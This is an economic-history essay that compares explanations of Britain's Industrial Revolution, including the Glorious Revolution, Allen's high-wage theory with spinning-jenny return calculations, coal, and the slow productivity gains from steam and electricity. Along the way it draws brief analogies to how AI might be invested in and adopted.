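In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Hanlon discusses speculation that AI may change how people develop technology and offers the rise of engineers as an earlier example. He calls history a limited guide and makes no forecast. Engineers took a century to account for just under 30% of patents because each had to learn the work and find clients. Copying software takes far less time than training an engineer, so the pace is probably the least useful part of the comparison.

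Mokyr's theory suggests also looking at whether AI systems can explain the materials and designs they find. If they find ones that work but that nobody can explain, people will have more recipes like the ironmakers', and each will be of little help in finding the next. If AI also produces explanations, practical recipes and the understanding of why they work will grow together, as they did with steam.

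Someone must also build what AI designs. When a colleague asked James Watt what most delayed the building of his engines, he answered that it was always "smith-work". His firm's early engines were unreliable and late because it could not hire enough skilled men, even though it could choose from the best in Britain. If AI designed machines faster than workshops could make them, the same shortage would limit production until robots could do the smith-work.

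## Political and legal institutions as the cause

A manufacturer who pays for skilled men and machines also needs to expect that nobody will confiscate the mill. Many economists therefore look for the origin of British growth in law and government. They focus mostly on the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the Dutch leader William of Orange invaded England at the invitation of seven prominent Englishmen. Parliament then gave him and his wife Mary the throne of James II.

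### The bargain between Parliament and the Crown

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, start from the problem that a king may not repay his loans. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but in a war for survival, money now matters more to him than loans later, so he may default. Lenders know this and lend little. Investors who fear that the king will take their property hold back for the same reason. A king who wants their money must therefore make promises that he can't easily break, which economists call credible commitments.

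The Stuart kings, who ruled from 1603, broke many promises. In 1617 the Crown made Londoners lend it about £96,000 for one year at 10% interest, and did not repay the loan until 1628. It sold monopolies in trades where other people already had businesses. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. Kings dismissed judges who ruled against them and could take disputes to a royal court, the Star Chamber, until Parliament abolished it in 1641.

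After 1688, only Parliament could approve new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes for the new king, William III, to fight a major war against France, which removed much of the Crown's motive for seizing property. William also had reason to keep the bargain because Parliament's side had removed two kings within forty years. North and Weingast think Parliament was unlikely to start confiscating property itself, because spending needed the agreement of both Crown and Parliament and the courts were independent of both.

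North and Weingast's main evidence is government debt, which rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40% of national income. The government paid 14% on its first large long-term loan, in 1693, and 3% by 1731. Heavier borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, so they conclude that lenders had come to trust the government. They infer that private property also became safer, citing the growth of banks and share trading, but acknowledge that they lacked the data for a full test.

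### What interest rates and land returns show

Other researchers found that the fall in interest rates was slow and not particular to Britain. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. In a working paper, they found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain even rose in the decades after 1688. Rates had also been falling before the Revolution. Sussman reports in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* that the rate London's city government paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with Amsterdam's.

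These findings don't explain the jump in the amount borrowed, but taxes account for much of it. Clark estimates in a draft book chapter, *Institutions*, that government spending averaged 2.2% of national income from 1600 to 1688, then quickly rose above 10%. A government with that much revenue can service far more debt. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new loan, as North and Weingast describe. The Revolution therefore changed public finance quickly, but the new taxes may have reassured lenders more than the new constitution did.

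Clark tested the claim about private property in a 1996 paper, which Gary Cox reviews in *Property Rights* (2016). If owners had feared confiscation before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, buyers would have paid less for land and houses and earned a higher yearly return on the price. That return should then have fallen after 1688. Clark collected returns on land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities held between 1540 and 1837, and found no such fall. He also found no link between returns and any political event of the seventeenth century, including the Civil War. The Glorious Revolution seems to have raised interest rates on private debt, according to a study of one prominent London banker's loans.

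Land values fall when property is in danger. In his draft chapter, Clark shows that farmland near Ghent, in Flanders, had lost more than 80% of its 1550s value by the 1580s, when armies were fighting over the region. The steady English returns are therefore good evidence that landowners did not expect to lose their land. They are weaker evidence about merchants, who owned the bullion in the Tower.

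Cox thinks common-law courts had protected most English property reasonably well since the thirteenth century, but that 1688 was a turning point for two kinds of rights. One was the right to trade overseas, which royal courts had helped to decide. The other was the right to develop property, which people had previously sought from both courtiers and members of Parliament. Both rights mattered for growth, but returns on charity land would not reveal a change in either.

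### Atlantic merchants

*The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) tries to explain why merchants won limits on the Crown in Britain and the Netherlands but not in Spain or Portugal. After about 1500, ships could reach the Americas and sail round Africa to Asia. Profits from this trade, which included the slave trade and colonial plunder, were small compared with national income, but they made some merchants very rich. Where kings were already fairly weak, much of the money went to merchants outside the royal circle, who used it to demand secure property and limits on royal power. In Spain, Portugal and to a large extent France, the Crown controlled the trade, so the profits strengthened the monarchy and its allies.

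Acemoglu and colleagues found that towns and incomes grew much faster after 1500 in the five countries that traded most across the Atlantic than in the rest of western Europe. Because successful countries might have been more likely to trade, the researchers also compared countries by the length of their Atlantic coast relative to their area, and got similar results. Atlantic ports grew much faster than other European cities, while Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities.

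The table gives average income per person in 1990 dollars and a score from 1 to 7 for how tightly institutions constrained the ruler. The averages are weighted by population.

| Year | Income, Atlantic traders | Income, rest of western Europe | Constraint score, Atlantic traders | Constraint score, rest of western Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 721 | 851 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| 1600 | 916 | 908 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
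| 1700 | 1,079 | 981 | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| 1800 (income: 1820) | 1,322 | 1,095 | 4.00 | 1.90 |

Incomes in the Atlantic countries rose by about 50% between 1500 and 1700, while their average score for constraints on rulers hardly changed. The score then more than doubled, but income grew slightly more slowly than before. This pattern doesn't fit well with the theory that limits on rulers caused the growth. It doesn't refute the theory, because the averages hide what happened in England and the Netherlands, which had far fewer people than France. Acemoglu and colleagues also call the income figures for these centuries educated guesses.

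More recently, Henriques and Palma found that checks on Spanish and Portuguese rulers declined gradually and that Spain's institutions became clearly different from England's only in the mid-seventeenth century (cited in Koyama 2026, *Political and Institutional Development in England*). If so, differences in medieval institutions can't explain why Spanish merchants lost out in the sixteenth century.

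The economy could also have shaped politics. In *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019), Kevin Narizny argues that commercial farming had already produced landowners who did not depend on royal favours, and that the settlement of 1689 reflected their strength. In *1688 and all that* (2016), Hodgson reports that more than a quarter of families already worked in trade, industry, building or mining in 1688 and received over a third of national income, a share that rose only slightly over the next seventy years.

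### Growth before and after 1688

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from wages and population that productivity began to grow around 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution. Their model allows only one change in the growth rate before 1810, so it might not detect a modest acceleration in the 1690s.

Output records don't show a break after 1688 either. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) cite Broadberry's estimates that income per person grew by 0.69% a year from the 1650s to the 1690s but by only 0.27% a year from then to the 1760s. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, tested more than 50 data series for sudden changes and found change throughout the second half of the seventeenth century but no break in the years after 1688. Hodgson puts the sharpest acceleration around 1760. His growth rate for 1700 to 1760, also from Broadberry's data, is 0.67% a year,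 more than twice the 0.27% that Ogilvie and Carus cite. His rates therefore probably measure total output, not income per person, in which case part of the acceleration reflects faster population growth.

Atlantic trade is also unlikely to have started English growth in 1600, because most of its expansion came later. According to Hodgson, English exports roughly doubled between 1640 and 1700. This increase could have strengthened the merchants who supported the Revolution, but it came too late to explain why workers began to leave farming at the start of the century.

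### Slower changes in the control of land

If institutions helped to start growth around 1600, they must have changed before then. One candidate is Henry VIII's sale of monastic land. He closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1541 and, short of money, sold most of their estates, with sales peaking in 1542–44. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared English parishes in a 2021 article and found that those where monasteries had earned more income went on to have more gentry, more enclosed land, more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside farming.

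Koyama describes how the sales also changed politics. When Queen Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, buyers feared losing their land, and areas with more former monastic land resisted her policy more strongly. The sales had created a group of owners with a stake in the new order more than a century before 1688. However, productivity growth began sixty years after the sales. The new owners may have needed that long to reorganise their estates, but the timing is also consistent with other sixteenth-century causes, such as printing.

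Robert Allen, in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), credits much of the improvement in English farming to yeomen, small farmers with secure rights to their land. In the sixteenth century royal courts began to protect tenants who held land by custom, and in the seventeenth these farmers raised crop yields in the open fields. Allen thinks the landlords who later enclosed those fields gained mainly through higher rents and added little to output. His account fits an onset in 1600 better than any explanation based on 1688, and it keeps North and Weingast's idea that secure property encourages investment. But the owners who gained security were farmers, whom judges protected against their landlords.

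Hodgson argues that the problem with English land rights was their rigidity. Landed families commonly used strict settlements, under which the current holder managed an estate for future heirs and could seldom sell or mortgage it. Around 1700, about a quarter of farmland was common land, which nobody could sell. Owners could ask Parliament for an Act to change these arrangements.

Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson counted three kinds of these Acts from 1700 to 1830. Estate Acts loosened strict settlements, enclosure Acts divided common land among private owners, and statutory authority Acts let promoters build roads, canals and other works. Hodgson uses their data to show that the number of Acts rose slowly until about 1750 and very fast after that. Between 1750 and 1830 Parliament passed more than 5,200 Acts on landed property, affecting up to 21% of England's surface.

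Bogart and Richardson think Parliament passed more such Acts because it met regularly after 1689. Hodgson replies that regular meetings made the Acts possible but don't explain why people wanted them sixty years later. He suggests that the 1688 revolution drew Britain into a long series of wars with France and Spain, which forced the government to build a modern system of borrowing, and that this system gave landowners more reason to use land as security for loans. He calls this a hypothesis because there is little data on industry's borrowing against land.

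The Acts can't have started growth, but their dates fit the canals and factories of the later eighteenth century. Parliament helped investors by overriding existing rights, often against the wishes of villagers who used the commons, which reverses part of North and Weingast's argument. The change was also far from complete, as Jones (2013) points out in *Economics without history*, since many ancient arrangements survived well into Victorian times.

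### European corporations and Chinese clans

In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini compare how people in Europe and China cooperated after about the year 1000. In China, families increasingly relied on clans, which traced their descent to a common ancestor, helped their members, educated boys and settled disputes. In Europe, where the Church had weakened ties among distant relatives, unrelated people formed corporations such as monasteries, guilds, universities and self-governing towns. Because their members were not kin, corporations needed written rules and ways to choose leaders, and Europeans later used similar methods to limit their kings. Corporations also made it easier for strangers to trade and share knowledge.

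This comparison can help explain why sustained growth began in Europe and not in China, but it can't explain why growth started around 1600, or why it started in England rather than Italy, which had flourishing towns and universities earlier.

Corporations could also hold growth back. Ogilvie and Carus describe Württemberg, a German state whose strong parliament consisted mostly of businessmen. It granted monopolies to guilds and merchant companies, and the guilds lasted until 1864. Prussia's more autocratic rulers abolished guilds after about 1808, and Prussia was more urban and grew faster.

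### Whether the settlement kept growth going

Those who credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688 with England's growth can reply that it sustained growth that had begun earlier. North and Weingast wrote that the English economy had already been expanding, and that limits on the Crown were necessary for development to continue. Bouscasse and colleagues allow that the political changes may have been important for later growth. This version of the argument implies only that growth should not collapse after 1688, so a slower growth rate does not count against it. Broadberry's finding that growth hardly ever reversed after 1700 supports it.

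The Dutch Republic is the main problem for this reply. It had no king, and large merchants and industrialists sat in its representative assemblies, yet its economy stagnated after about 1670. Ogilvie and Carus attribute this partly to business elites who used their power to protect their own profits. In Poland, noble landowners dominated a very strong parliament and used it to keep peasants in serfdom. The British Parliament protected slave owners, and from 1815 to 1846 it taxed imported grain to benefit landlords. Ogilvie and Carus conclude that growth depends on whether rules apply equally to everyone. They suggest England had fewer harmful privileges partly because it lacked paid local officials to enforce them.

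Koyama defends a narrower claim, that 1688 mattered because it produced a stable alliance of powerful people who broadly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the Crown's powers, and so gave Britain domestic peace. This could explain why Britain had no later civil war on the same scale. North and Weingast admit that nobody has the evidence to know what would have happened if the Stuarts had won. The settlement probably made a reversal less likely, but the Dutch and German cases show that a strong parliament was not enough to sustain growth.

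### Predictions for a new technology

If North and Weingast are right, a new technology that needs expensive equipment will spread fastest where investors trust the government not to change the terms once the equipment is built. For AI, that would mean more data centres and power stations in countries whose courts and legislatures can restrain the executive. Their theory also implies that a government can discourage investment without confiscating anything, if investors fear that it will.

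Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the early profits also affect politics, and that the result depends on who receives them. Independent firms that grow rich from AI would push for limits on the government, while a government that controls the technology would become harder to restrain. But merchants sought protection for themselves, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the institutions they won oligarchic. Even if AI firms won such limits, the theory gives no reason to expect that most people would share political power.

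The history of the property Acts suggests that existing owners can be an obstacle. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that the Glorious Revolution ended a "vetocracy", a system in which too many people could block change, and asks whether countries could do the same today. On this view, countries where neighbours and landowners can delay a power line for years would gain less from AI, even if their property rights were secure.

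A government that overrides such objections needs support from those who might lose. *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (Palladium, 2022) quotes Mokyr and Nye, who describe a bargain in which large landowners and rising businessmen shared the gains from growth and backed uniform national rules over local privileges. If they are right, a new technology should meet less resistance where powerful groups that could block it receive part of the profits. Ogilvie and Carus's evidence suggests that established firms may ask for protection from competitors in return for their support, as the Württemberg guilds did. AI licensing rules that only existing firms could meet would give them such protection and slow growth.

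## High wages, coal and trade as the cause

Even where the law protects investors, nobody has reason to buy a machine that costs more than the labour it saves. The economic historian Robert Allen builds his explanation of the Industrial Revolution on this point. He argues that in eighteenth-century Britain labour was expensive compared with machinery, and coal was cheap, so machines that used more capital and fuel to save labour were profitable there but lost money elsewhere. Because developing a machine also costs money, only people in Britain had good reason to invent them. Allen's *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) traces both the high wages and the cheap energy to a trade boom that Britain's imperial policies created.

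### Whether a spinning jenny paid

Allen's main test case is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, built in the 1760s. A woman using a spinning wheel spun one thread at a time, but the jenny let her spin several at once by turning a single wheel that drove a row of spindles.

*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007) argues that the idea behind the spinning jenny was simple and that the hard part was making the machine work. Hargreaves spent about three years on this, with money from Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant. Allen thinks the whole project cost no more than £500, which was worth spending only if people would use the machine.

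Allen calculated the return on buying a 24-spindle jenny for use at home. He found no prices for machines of that size, so he used half the price of the larger ones in workshops. For wages he used figures that the English agricultural writer Arthur Young collected in the late 1780s. A jenny cost an English spinner about 134 days' full-time pay and a French spinner about 311.

The number of working days the jenny saved each year is

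ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of days in the year on which she spun, D is the share of each day she spent spinning, and P is how many times more she produced per hour with the jenny. Allen's most likely values are 250 days, 40% and 3, which give a saving of about 67 full days a year. The return r is the interest rate at which ten years of savings, after maintenance, exactly repay the purchase price:

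J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to 10

J is the price of the jenny, w is a day's pay and m is yearly maintenance, which Allen set at 10% of the price.

| | England | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full-time pay per day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Gain per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
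| Return per year | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. Allen repeated the calculation with other values for D and P. The English return ranged from 12% to 59%, and the French return reached 15% only in the most favourable case. He estimated a loss for India, though he had to guess what a jenny would have cost there.

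Adoption of the jenny matched these results. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories, although the French government had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted it.

The comparison between England and France depends as much on the price of the jenny as on wages. At Young's exchange rate of two sous to the penny, French spinners earned 28% less than English ones, but a French jenny cost two thirds more. At the English price, Allen's formula would give a French spinner a return of about 22%, enough to make a jenny worth buying. Jennies may have been expensive in France partly because few French workshops could make them. If so, the British mechanics whom Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda emphasise would explain some of the difference that Allen attributes to wages.

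### If the spinner keeps working

Allen assumes that a woman with a jenny spins the same amount of yarn as before in less time. In his central case, her spinning falls from 100 full days a year to 33. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that a poor spinner would have kept working and sold three times as much yarn. On that assumption, the return rises to 139% in England and 54% in France. If so, the jenny was very profitable in France too, and wages don't explain why French spinners turned it down.

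Allen later agreed that this was more realistic, but replied that spinning is only part of making yarn. Someone must also clean the cotton, comb it into loose strands (carding) and wind the finished yarn. He estimates that a pound of coarse yarn took 2.07 days of work by hand, including one day of spinning. A jenny that triples spinning speed therefore cuts the total only to about 1.4 days.

With the machine, a woman who did every step herself for 100 days a year would make about 71 pounds of yarn instead of 48. The extra yarn would be worth about 48 days' pay. At Allen's prices, the machine would return about 22% in England, while in France ten years of gains would repay only about half its cost.

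Allen's calculation supports his conclusion for women who did all the work themselves. A spinner who could get carded cotton from neighbours or a merchant would come closer to the critics' figures. The French result therefore depends on how households divided the work, and the calculation includes no evidence about this.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese offer a different economic explanation in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*. A machine has to be paid for in advance, so it is profitable only if sales then grow enough to cover the cost. They argue that for some time sales grew that much only in England. Allen also gives market size a role. He argues that the Netherlands, where wages were also high, lacked invention because the Dutch imported their cotton cloth and had no cotton industry to mechanize.

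### Whether builders' wages were high

Allen also argues that labour in general was expensive in England. He finds that wages relative to the cost of capital were similar in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, then diverged after 1600. By the eighteenth century the English ratio was as much as two and a half times the French one. These figures rest mostly on building workers' pay, as recorded in the accounts of institutions such as hospitals and abbeys.

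Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found that many of the London "wages" in these accounts were what contractors charged for their men. From the mid-seventeenth century, large contractors did most of the building for London institutions, and they paid their men less than they charged and kept the difference. She estimates that London workers received 20–30% less than historians had thought, which would put their pay below Amsterdam's and only a little above the rest of north-western Europe's until 1780.

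Allen (2017), in *Real Wages Once More*, accepted that contractors took a margin but thought it was much smaller than Stephenson had estimated. He used the same pay records as Stephenson, those of William Kempster, a mason who worked on St Paul's Cathedral. Most of Kempster's masons earned either 24 or 30 pence a day. Allen took the higher rate, which matched the figure he had been using, to be the pay of master craftsmen, and the lower rate to be the pay of journeymen, who were less skilled. He calculated that if Kempster's day rates were typical, his own figures were about 9% too high for craftsmen and 18% too high for labourers, which would still leave London wages well above those in most of Europe and Asia.

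But Allen doubts that they were typical, because most building workers were paid by the piece rather than by the day and could earn more by working faster. In the royal dockyards, labourers on piece rates earned 37% more than those on day rates between 1805 and 1811. He infers that most London builders earned more than Kempster's men, and probably more than his original figures. But dockyard pay during a major war is weak evidence about London builders a century earlier.

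In *Mistaken wages*, Stephenson (2019) replied that piece rates can't save the high-wage theory and that, on the new evidence, English wages were no higher than elsewhere in Europe. She had argued in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* (2018) that the "labourers" in the old figures were semi-skilled, and that unskilled men often earned little more than half as much.

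Her findings matter more for living standards than for the incentive to adopt machines. Pseudoerasmus (2016) notes in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* that lower take-home pay doesn't tell us how much firms paid for labour. If a contractor charged 30 pence for a day's work and paid the worker 24, a client who replaced that work with a machine still saved 30. Even if spinners had earned 30% less than Allen assumed, his original formula would give an English return of about 21%.

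The same blogger raises a harder problem for Allen, which is that Scotland industrialized at almost the same time as England despite having different wages. Adam Smith, whom Allen cites as evidence that English wages were high, thought Scottish wages were lower.

### Whether spinners' wages were high

The jenny replaced spinners, so their pay is the more direct test of the high-wage explanation. Allen assumed that for most of the eighteenth century a good full-time spinner could spin a pound of yarn a day and earn 8 pence for it. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, checked this against account books, workhouse records and the papers of cloth merchants. They found that most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day and spun about two and a half pounds a week. Even the most productive quarter of the women working for Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier, averaged only about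 four pounds a week.

Allen replied that these women worked part-time. A typical spinner working 40% of a full day would earn 40% of 8 pence, or 3.2 pence, which matches the account books. He also argued that women in spinning schools and charity schemes were unusually slow, and pointed to a workshop in Newbury where spinners spun more than ten pounds a week on average.

Humphries and Schneider reply in *Losing the Thread* that the Newbury workshop was itself a charity and made low-grade yarn for 2 pence a pound or slightly less. They think many spinners worked full days whenever merchants had wool or cotton to give them. They also cite tests that Thomas Jefferson ran on the women he enslaved, who spun about half a pound of coarse cotton a day when they worked through all the daylight hours.

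The two sides get different estimates of a spinner's daily output from the same footnote in an 1823 history of the cotton trade. The footnote gives the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 as 9 pence. Allen divided this by a servant's daily pay and got about a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider used the footnote's statement that it took three adults to keep one weaver supplied, and got a little over half a pound a day.

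Allen's result depends on how many hours spinners worked, which is disputed. In his original formula, the English return on a jenny falls below 15% once full-time pay drops below about 3.8 pence a day. The jenny was therefore a marginal purchase even in England if women earned 3 to 4 pence for a full day, but Allen's case stands if they earned it in less than half a day. The records show how much yarn women returned and when, but not how many hours they worked.

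Humphries and Schneider's argument about timing is stronger. Merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn, so a rising price per pound would have given them a reason to look for a machine. Humphries and Schneider's data show no such rise in the decades before the jenny. Allen had earlier reported that spinners' earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he left that figure out of his 2018 reply. High wages could still explain why the jenny appeared in England rather than France, but not why it appeared in the 1760s.

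Humphries and Schneider also suggest that employers wanted machines to make better use of cheap child labour. Allen replies that women still worked the jenny, only fewer of them, so it saved less money when their wages were lower. This is a good reply for the jenny but a weaker one for the later factory machines that children could tend.

Nobody has collected similar account-book evidence for French spinners. If Young overstated their pay too, the pay gap between the countries could be as large as Allen thought.

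### Coal and the land it replaced

Cheap coal is the other half of Allen's theory, and it explains steam power better than it explains spinning, since the jenny was turned by hand. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that few people outside the coalfields could afford to run one. At a coal mine the fuel was nearly free, so mine owners could use an inefficient engine while engineers improved it.

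Wrigley's argument about coal depends less on its price than on the fact that it doesn't have to be grown. He calculated that an acre of well-managed woodland could supply about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. British mines produced about 15 million tons in 1800, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken about 15 million acres, roughly a quarter of Great Britain, which also needed land for food, wool and timber. Coal removed the limit that land placed on fuel, and Bouscasse and colleagues measure a resulting fall in the importance of land after 1760.

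Allen's argument is about why people in Britain developed coal-burning machines, and Wrigley's is about why growth did not stop when the land ran out. Clark's point that early textile mills could have run on water power instead of coal is an objection to Allen's account of how the Industrial Revolution began, but not to Wrigley's account of the nineteenth century.

In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) compared the growth of European cities near to and far from coalfields. Because people may have looked harder for coal near growing cities, they also used the distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's coal formed. City growth could not have affected where those rocks lay. They found that closeness to coal had a strong effect on city size from 1800 onwards, and estimate that coal explains at least 60% of the growth in European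 city populations from 1750 to 1900.

The date of the effect matters as much as its size, because coal had been in the ground all along but attracted people only once there were machines and furnaces to use it. The result is therefore good evidence about where industry went, but little evidence about why people invented the machines. It is also consistent with Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda's finding that closeness to coal explained little about where English textile workers lived, since their study covered only one industry in one country.

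### A blockade, the slave trade and naval recruitment

Other researchers have looked for similar natural experiments, which are events that affected some places more than others for reasons unrelated to how those places were already developing.

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade. Smugglers had to take longer routes, so British yarn became much harder to get in northern France but not much harder in the south. French spinning capacity roughly quadrupled during the wars, and it grew most where protection from British yarn had increased most. The difference in growth between regions at the 75th and 25th percentiles of protection was about as large as the average region's capacity in 1812. Decades after the blockade ended, the better-protected regions still had more spinning.

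This is awkward for a strict version of Allen's theory, since French wages had not caught up with English ones. French firms could run spinning machines profitably when they didn't have to compete with cheaper British yarn, and the lead they gained lasted. But the machines they were buying by 1803 were far better than Hargreaves's jenny, and British inventors had already paid to develop them, so the blockade shows only that France could adopt such machines, not that it would have invented them.

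*Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2022) examines the profits of slavery, which was part of the trade boom that Allen credits for high British wages. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it compensated slaveholders, and the payment records show where they lived. Areas with many slaveholders had been no richer than others before the 1640s, but by the 1830s they had less farming, more property wealth and more cotton mills nearby.

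Success in industry might have paid for plantations, so the researchers used weather at sea to isolate the effect of slave wealth on industry. Bad weather made some slaving voyages longer and deadlier, and traders who lost money this way were more likely to quit. Their home areas had less slave wealth in 1833. Using a model of the economy, the researchers estimate that slave wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5%, and raised income in the places most involved by more than 40%. Slave wealth therefore had a large effect on where British industry grew, but the national gain is small compared with the 60% rise in income per person between 1760 and 1850.

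Caprettini, Trew and Voth (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, provide the most direct test of the idea that scarce labour leads people to adopt machines. During the wars with France, the British navy took large numbers of men, especially from places its warships could easily reach. Farmers there adopted more labour-saving machines, such as threshing machines. They were only slightly more likely to adopt new technology that didn't save labour, so they probably weren't just more open to new technology in general.

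Labour scarcity also had a larger effect where skilled workers were plentiful. This supports both Allen and Mokyr, because farmers who were short of labour still needed someone who could build and repair a threshing machine. But the machine already existed, so the study is about farmers' decisions to use it.

### Machines designed for high wages

Allen extends his theory to the modern world. Rich countries develop most new technology, and they design it to save expensive labour. That makes the technology less profitable in poor countries, which use less of it and fall further behind.

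That disadvantage need not last if the machines get cheaper. Allen notes that the jenny's successor, the mule, was profitable in many countries by 1850, though he thinks nobody would have invented it without the high wages of eighteenth-century England. By his formula, halving the price of the French jenny would have raised its return from 2.5% to about 31%. On this theory, high wages determine where people first use a labour-saving technology, and a steep fall in its price, like the fall in the price of computing, would spread it to places where labour is cheap.

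## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

A machine can become cheap and popular long before it does much for national output. Economists have studied this delay mainly in general-purpose technologies, which spread to most industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worry that economists have added too many others to the list, including lasers and the waterwheel, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions.

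### How to measure one technology's contribution

A technology raises output per worker in two ways. Workers get more of it to use, and it becomes cheaper to supply. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adapted a formula that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used for computers:

c = s × k + γ × a

Here c is the technology's contribution to growth in output per worker, s is the share of national income that its owners earn from it, and k is the growth of its capital per worker. In the second term, a is productivity growth in the industry that supplies the technology, and γ is that industry's output as a share of national output.

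Between 1870 and 1910, steam engine horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9% a year, and income from engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying these gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts then added the gain from the falling cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year, which brings the total contribution of steam engines to about 0.14 points a year.

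Crafts warns that this does not measure how much slower growth would have been without steam. Mill owners who couldn't buy engines would have invested in something else, perhaps more water wheels. The formula also leaves out indirect gains, such as those from reorganising a factory around a new source of power.

### Steam power in Britain

Crafts's estimates for steam are in percentage points of growth in output per worker a year:

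| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity during the decades that historians call the Industrial Revolution. It contributed most about 80 years after Watt's patent of 1769, and even then most of the gain came from railways.

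Mill owners had good reasons to delay switching to steam. One steam horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power remained competitive in many trades. Steam did not supply as much power as water until around 1830, when each provided about 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had begun to use more economical high-pressure engines early in the century, but these did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

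After that, costs fell quickly. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour and Watt's burned 12.5 lb, but the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only about 5 lb. By 1870 steam power cost £8 per horsepower a year, and steam supplied nine times as much power as water.

Crafts thinks the indirect gains from steam were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had grown into large industrial centres by using canals. Indirect gains may have been much larger after 1850, when better engines made bigger factories practical. If so, steam's full effect came even later than the table suggests.

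### Small contribution, large escape

These estimates are hard to reconcile with Bouscasse and colleagues' view that coal, and especially steam, made land much less important to output after 1760.

Separating coal from steam engines resolves some of the conflict. Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1800. If they ran for 4,000 hours a year and burned 12.5 to 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, they used 0.8 to 1.9 million of the 15 million tons that British mines produced that year. At least seven eighths of the coal therefore went to other uses, mainly heat for homes and industry. Crafts's figures for steam leave out the land that this coal saved.

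The formula also gives little weight to anything cheap and plentiful, because it measures a technology by what its owners earn. Those earnings reflect the value of adding a little more of it, which could be far smaller than the loss from having none. Drinking water, for example, accounts for a tiny share of national income, though nobody could live without it.

Crafts's accounts for the whole economy weight capital at 40% and labour at 60%, with no separate share for land, so they can't show directly that a shortage of land became less severe. But an earlier paper, Crafts (2002), is consistent with the shortage easing. In it, Crafts concluded that steam's effect was small and late, but that new technology as a whole let Britain absorb rapid population growth without a fall in living standards.

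The two accounts still conflict over steam, but coal burned for heat could explain much of the early fall in land's importance even without steam power.

### Electric motors and redesigned factories

American factories took a long time to benefit from electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of their mechanical power, according to David (1990), and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

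Factories built for steam or water power used long rotating shafts and belts to carry motion to the machines. Many owners at first added electric motors to this system, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some power but left the building and the work much as before.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey buildings. They could place machines in the order materials moved through the plant, instead of wherever the shafts ran. Workers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

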